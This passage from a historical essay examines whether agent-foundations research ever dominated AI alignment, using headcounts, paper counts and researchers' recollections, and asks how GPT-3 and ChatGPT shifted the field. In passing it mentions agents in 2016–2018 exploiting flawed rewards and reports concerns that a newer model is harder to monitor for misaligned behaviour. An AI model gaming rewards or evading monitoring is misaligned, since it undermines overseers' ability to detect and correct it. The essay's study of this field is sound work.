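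Many of these readers went on to LessWrong, which Asterisk's *Rat Traps* calls the "de facto common room" of the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The article mentions members' "mini-treatises on decision theory" as typical posts. Someone who entered the field this way could easily read a lot about idealised agents before seeing a paper on reward learning.

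How often people posted can distort the picture even if every post is accurate. Suppose a fraction s of researchers work on agent foundations, and each posts k times as often as a researcher in another area. Someone who judges the field by its posts will then see a share of

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

As a rough illustration, suppose the agent foundations researchers were the 26% of full-time researchers who worked at MIRI in September 2018. If they posted three times as often as everyone else, they would write 51% of the posts and would look like half the field. If they published only 0.4 times as many formal papers per person, they would produce 12% of the papers, which is close to agent foundations' share in the recount of Larks's 2018 review. Nobody has measured these publishing rates, and some MIRI staff did other work, but ordinary differences in publishing habits could produce both impressions.

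Machine-learning researchers had reasons to be less visible as alignment researchers. Shah said that researchers often could not explain in conference papers why they were doing the work, because reviewers would object. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by AGI safety and the reviewer did not believe in AGI. If a researcher left out the motive to avoid such a review, the paper would look like ordinary machine learning.

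Company researchers also kept some of their thinking private. Christiano said that by 2017 he expected learning from human feedback to work pretty well with language models. This expectation influenced his choice of research and his discussions at OpenAI, but he admitted that his public writing did not make it clear. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that AI would advance mainly through more computing power, and never released it.

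From November 2018 onwards, MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private hid its newer research from forum readers more than it hid agent foundations. MIRI's theorists continued to post some of their work, and the older essays stayed online.

### Testing the explanation

If these mechanisms are the cause, people who learned about the field from forums should overestimate the dominance of agent foundations more than people who read the field's papers. Nobody has surveyed the two groups, so testing this prediction depends on a handful of individuals.

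Larks and Shah, who both followed the formal literature closely, support it, since by 2019 neither treated agent foundations as the field's main approach.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a LessWrong post replying to Ngo, tries to show that alignment theory came before the experiments. The first relevant experiment the writer could think of was DeepDream, a Google program from 2015 that filled photographs with dog-like shapes, and the next examples were language models from 2024 onwards. This leaves out the boat-racing, Atari and gridworld experiments of 2016 to 2018, in which trained agents exploited flawed rewards. The writer headed one part of the post an "uninformed take" on agent foundations and machine learning, so the post is poor evidence about the period, though it is good evidence of what a later forum reader knows about it.

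Another forum reader, who became heavily involved in alignment discussions on LessWrong in 2019, does not fit this pattern. Looking back in 2023, this reader chose a post co-written by Shah, about a machine-learning method from CHAI, as representative of the years before 2020. The post described how a household robot might infer from the state of a house what its owners care about, so that it would not break a vase while cleaning. The reader said that the example was not cherry-picked and that countless similar posts were easy to find. The example suited the reader's argument that researchers had expected such problems to be harder than GPT-4 made them look, but someone who remembered the forum as mainly decision theory would be unlikely to have chosen it.

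Both traditions appeared on the forums, where Christiano explained amplification and Shah published his series on value learning. A regular reader in 2019 would have seen plenty of prosaic alignment, perhaps more than someone who had read only the older essays.

A more serious weakness of the test is that almost all the retrospective accounts come from people who write on these forums. Machine-learning researchers who read only conference papers seldom write histories of AI alignment, so there is almost no comparison group for the forum readers. Visibility probably explains part of the common story, since the difference between posts and papers is large and well documented, but it is unknown how much.

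### Where the memory is accurate

The memory of agent foundations as dominant is correct for 2014 and 2015, because MIRI then did most of the technical work that people recognised as AI safety. Someone who formed an impression of the field in those years and paid less attention afterwards would have no reason to revise it, but would be wrong to apply it to 2019.

MIRI's influence on ideas also outlasted its lead in staff. Shah had read almost nothing about AI safety when he joined CHAI's machine-learning programme in late 2017, yet he initially thought of the problem as constructing a utility function. He didn't reach roughly his later views until about the middle of 2019. He would be classed under machine learning throughout in a headcount, even though the problem he thought he was solving was close to the one MIRI had described.

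Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, makes a stronger claim for this kind of influence. By "ontology" he means the basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject. He says mainstream machine learning had no place for concepts such as corrigibility and mesa-optimizers (trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal), both of which MIRI researchers helped introduce. He thinks such concepts have turned out to describe language models better than the standard ones, in which designers give a system its goals by setting a reward. He now regrets that he, Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed so hard for engagement with the standard concepts.

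If he is right, agent-foundations researchers helped supply the vocabulary that prosaic researchers use. This is a kind of centrality that counts of staff and money don't measure. It still differs from what the common story claims, because a researcher can use the word "corrigibility" while training reward models and never prove a theorem about idealised agents. His argument also covers concepts that came from elsewhere, such as situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

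People also tend to treat MIRI as a stand-in for the whole field. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people hold back unusual ideas because they imagine MIRI has already tried them and failed without writing it up. A theorist whom MIRI had supported said, in a reply to Wentworth, that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. Treating MIRI as the field could therefore make agent foundations look larger than it was while MIRI was confident, and more completely finished than it was after MIRI lost confidence.

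MIRI admitted that its private research directions had failed only seven months after GPT-3. The failure had no obvious connection to language models, but the timing may have encouraged people to attribute it to them.

### Hindsight on both sides

Supporters of prosaic alignment can now say that events proved them right, which looks more impressive if they began as a fringe. The researchers have been fairly careful about such claims. Christiano said he expected his reading of his own record to be very biased. He also acknowledged that he was wrong in 2018 and 2019, when he mainly expected advanced AI to resemble DeepMind's game-playing systems, with reinforcement learning using most of the computing power.

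In autumn 2018 he did record a 7.5% chance that by 2028 training on short tasks, with human feedback or other easily obtained signals, would produce transformative AI. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training would by then produce models capable enough to be transformative, but that engineering problems would delay their effects by five to ten years. He thought these odds were probably higher than almost anyone else in machine learning would have given. The forecasts showed foresight, but their 15% total also shows that the leading advocate of prosaic alignment did not expect AI development to take the route it did.

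Some memories of having been marginal are probably accurate, but they describe researchers' standing among their colleagues rather than within alignment research. Ngo recalled that most of the researchers he met at DeepMind in 2018 thought the company's goal of building AGI was eccentric. The technical AGI safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds. Someone on that team could truthfully remember being on the fringe of DeepMind, and people who heard this later might think it meant the fringe of alignment research, where the team was one of the largest groups.

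Supporters of agent foundations also have a reason to remember a golden age, because saying that a field has lost its way implies that it was once on the right path. Ngo admitted that readers could see him as promoting his own work. He had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, including his time at DeepMind, and took it up only about two years before writing his history. His high opinion of the early theory is therefore a later judgement, not a memory of what he thought in 2018.

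The idea that agent foundations used to dominate is of some use to both groups, so neither has much reason to correct it, though they disagree about almost everything else.

Even careful participants now struggle to establish what MIRI was trying to do. In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's history, Wei Dai wrote that a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving, friendly AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited a plan from around 2013, said he could remember no clear retraction, and mentioned something Taylor had told him after 2016 about recruitment for a serious push towards AGI. Another commenter doubted the claim because Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he lost hope in 2015. On such questions, MIRI's posts from the time are safer evidence than recollections ten years later.

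## Before and after GPT-3: did language models change the balance?

The common story conflates the number of people who worked in the field, the share of them who did machine-learning-based alignment work, and the share who worked on language models. The table gives a rough value for each before and after GPT-3.

| Quantity | Before GPT-3 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical researchers | About 50 | About 237 | About 620 |
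| Share doing machine-learning-based work | 74% to 87% | About 90% | Up to 99% |
| Share working on language models | About 7% | 25% to 46% | 13% to 51% |

The first column uses the headcount from September 2018, except for the last row, which gives the share of the best-known works of 2016–2020 that dealt with text. The 2022 figures come from *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), which lists the field's groups with rough headcounts. Its total is probably too low, because it includes only a few academics. The 2025 figures come from the list of organisations that projects each one's present staff backwards, so it is unreliable for earlier years but reasonable for 2025. Even its 2025 figures can be far off, since it lists ten technical staff at CHAI, while someone at the centre put the number at about 18.

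### The size of the field

An exponential curve rising 21% a year best fits the numbers from the 2025 list. At that rate, the field would have grown nearly sevenfold between 2010 and 2020, and only 2.6-fold between 2020 and 2025. Charts based on the list show slow growth until 2020 and fast growth afterwards, which looks like a turning point at GPT-3, but any exponential looks flat in its early years because the numbers are small.

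The growth rates from actual counts don't show a sudden acceleration either. The count rose from 50 people in 2018 to 237 in 2022, or about 48% a year, and then to 620 in 2025, or about 38% a year. Farquhar's spending figures, including his forecast for 2017, had risen by about 80% a year from 2014. Spending and headcount aren't directly comparable, and each count covers a slightly different set of groups, but the field was clearly growing fast before language models could do much.

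The dates when organisations opened are better evidence of a break. Organisations that opened in 2021 have about 110 people on the 2025 list, compared with 46 for those that opened from 2017 to 2020. The list omits some earlier groups, including Ought, so the real contrast is smaller. It also depends on a few organisations, since Anthropic, the training programme MATS, the research centre Constellation and the non-profit Redwood Research account for 88 of the 110 people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so some of its staff were already working in the field.

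### The share of machine-learning work

MIRI had about 26% of the field's full-time researchers in 2018 and less than 5% in 2022, when Thomas and Eli listed 11 research staff there. Adding the game theorists at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a two-person project on the theory of agents brings the theorists' share in 2022 to about 9%. MIRI's team had shrunk since early 2020, but that explains little of the fall. If it had kept all 20 of its researchers, its share would still have dropped to about 8%, because the rest of the field had grown so much.

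By 2025 the groups classed under agent foundations had eight people, 1.3% of the 620: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. According to the list, MIRI's technical research closed in 2024, and MIRI is now classed as an advocacy organisation. Eight is too low because the list leaves out most theorists who work alone, but three times as many would still be less than 4%.

Conference papers show a similar pattern. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other safety research grew, while the number of agent foundations papers went from six to eight.

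Conferences take months to review papers, so most of the 2020 papers probably predate GPT-3. Agent foundations already accounted for less than a fifth of them, and interpretability for more than half. With only 34 papers, each one moves the shares by about three percentage points. Silva counted research on adversarial inputs as safety if it concerned language models, but as "reliability" if it concerned ordinary image classifiers. This rule exaggerates the growth of safety research after 2020, because a researcher who applied the same method to text instead of images would have entered the count. If Silva had also counted the image research as safety, agent foundations would have had an even smaller share at the start.

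Prosaic alignment's share was already at least 74% before GPT-3, so it could rise by at most 26 percentage points afterward. Language models may have raised it to nearly 100%, but they did not create the majority.

People in the field nevertheless remember a larger change. Gavin, who compiled an index of live research agendas in 2023, introduced the theoretical agendas with "This used to be all we could do" and wrote that the agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he arrived. But two-thirds of the formal papers in Larks's 2018 review were about systems that learn. Gavin's index also includes reward learning, debate and interpretability, which people were already working on in 2018.

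The definition still matters a lot in his figures. The agendas he filed under theory add up to about 70 people, counting only those for which he gave a headcount. That is nearly as many as the 80 he estimated for the most ambitious kind of interpretability. Theory in this broad sense probably grew after 2018, but it was still very small next to the roughly 1,000 people he put under "prosaic alignment".

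### The share of language-model work

In 2022, about a quarter of the people on Thomas and Eli's list were in groups they described as working on language models. Adding OpenAI's alignment researchers, Ought, and a project on truthful AI, all of which used language models by then, raises the share to 46%. On the 2025 list, only 13% of the staff are in groups classed under language-model safety. But most groups that do interpretability, evaluations, monitoring or control (keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned) also study language models, and including them raises the share to about half. Less than 5% of the staff are in groups classed under reinforcement learning, which was the main subject of experiments before GPT-3.

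This is by far the largest of the changes, and it also changed the meaning of "prosaic alignment". Gavin's 1,000 people were doing what he called "nudging base models by optimising their output", which means training a language model on human or AI judgements of its answers. Many were presumably trying to make a product usable, whereas Christiano's definition requires that they be trying to align advanced AI. Counting them as prosaic alignment researchers drops the test of motive that kept academic work on robustness out of the earlier counts.

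The figure of 1,000 is also a guess. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a later edition of the same index, renamed the category "iterative alignment" and estimated that more than 500 people worked on it, though nobody suggests the work had shrunk. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, compared with about one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

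Academic interest came later than GPT-3. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted fewer than 340 papers on language models a year at five large conferences through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Safety papers in Silva's count rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. By 2025, training models on preferences had become an ordinary academic subject, and *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) counted more than 200 papers a year on it. This timing suggests that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drove the growth more than GPT-3 did.

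### A trend already under way

If the change began before GPT-3, machine-learning work should have made up most of the field by 2020 and grown fairly steadily afterwards. The headcounts and papers from 2018 fit this, as does the growth in spending from 2014. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that annual AI safety publications had been rising since 2016 and tentatively attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

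An existing trend best explains why most of the field worked on machine learning, but it explains much less well why researchers turned from games to text. That move had begun by 2019, when OpenAI's team started working on language models, but one team's change of direction is not enough to predict that conference papers on safety would more than triple in a year.

### Language models as evidence about AGI

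Another possibility is that GPT-3 persuaded people that existing methods might well lead to AGI. If so, people who already worried about AGI should have been the first to change direction, within a year or two and before there was a popular product. New groups did appear in that period. Anthropic, Redwood Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center all started in 2021, and Conjecture, which worked on aligning language models, announced itself in April 2022.

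Opinions also seem to have changed. In 2019 Rohin Shah gave a probability of at most 40% to AGI from "essentially current techniques", and Adam Gleave gave a lower probability to a similar claim. In 2022 Thomas was about 95% confident that deep learning would scale to AGI, and Eli was more than 80% confident. Thomas also thought it less than 10% likely that mathematical work on logic and decision theory would help align AGI.

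If one person had moved from 35% to 80%, their odds would have risen from about 0.54 to 4. That would take evidence from those years about seven times as likely if existing methods lead to AGI as if they don't. Moving from 35% to 95% would take evidence about 35 times as likely. That is a lot of evidence to get from a few language models. Some of the gap is probably due to the wording of the questions, because "deep learning will scale" leaves more room for new ideas than "essentially current techniques". The estimates also come from four different people, none of whom represents the field.

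A change of opinion this large matters more as a reason to stop working on the alternatives than as a reason to do machine-learning research, which Gleave and Shah were already doing.

### Commercial usefulness

GPT-3 could do many things, but getting it to do them took skill. Methods for making a model follow its user's intentions were therefore commercially valuable, whatever anyone thought about AGI. A machine-learning professor who had helped to write a research agenda on reward modelling argues that other researchers took up alignment because of this commercial value, not out of curiosity or fear of extinction. He remembers students who wanted to work on it and professors who told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years, he says, almost everyone accepted that there was an alignment problem, but most did not think it threatened human survival. He also says that pragmatic safety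 research had been slowly gaining ground before it surged in 2020.

If usefulness drove the growth, the growth should be concentrated in companies and in methods that improve products, and research on dangers that customers never meet should lag behind. The figures fit this quite well. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted, 38% were on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training, and 1.3% (28 papers) were on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability accounted for about 20% of companies' research papers on generative AI and 14% of universities', and that the companies' safety work was concentrated in alignment and testing.

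Interpretability, the largest category in Silva's count at 35%, fits less well because its commercial value is less obvious. Companies also don't seem to have given safety a much larger share of their staff. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and OpenAI's two safety researchers had been just under 4% of its staff in 2017. Most of the growth in company safety teams could have come from companies getting bigger.

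### New money

More money should have helped every kind of research that could absorb it, including theory. It would have changed the balance only if funders preferred one kind. Some funders did support theory. Gavin's index lists very roughly £50 million for one plan to develop mathematically verified AI, and small grants for several projects with one to three people each.

Most of the new money for training language models, though, came from the companies that sold the models and from those companies' investors. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which was meant to align much more capable systems. Gavin valued that computing power at about $100 million. Money is therefore largely part of the commercial explanation. The field's largest donor had preferred machine learning to MIRI's theory since 2016, so that preference cannot explain a change after 2020.

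The explanations therefore seem to apply to different groups of people. GPT-3 probably led many people who already worked on AI risk to change direction in 2021 and 2022. Commercial usefulness better explains the much larger number of researchers who arrived after ChatGPT, most of whom had never worked on AI risk and so had not switched from agent foundations or any other part of the field.

### Two meanings of "vindicated"

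People who say language models vindicated prosaic alignment may mean that its forecast of how people would build advanced AI was right. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks descended from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Christiano was right to take this possibility seriously, though he expected a different route to it.

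This success does not settle his dispute with MIRI, which was mainly about whether anyone could align such a system rather than whether anyone would build one.

The other meaning is that the methods work well enough to make language models useful, which most people could not have known in 2017. But Christiano's question was about systems that might become much more capable than the people overseeing them. Success on today's models is only weak evidence that a method will keep working on those systems, although a method that fails today is unlikely to be safe on them.

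Several people who followed the methods closely were doubtful. In 2022 Thomas thought that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not address the core problems, although he was then studying under John Wentworth, who favours theory. Gavin thought the large companies were relying on scalable oversight, which includes amplification and debate, and that it would work only if there were no huge jumps in capability. The professor who credited commercial usefulness feared that alignment would work well enough to make AI very useful but not to make it safe.

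Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Training on human judgements, which spread from Atari games to chatbots, depends on people being able to tell when a system has behaved badly.
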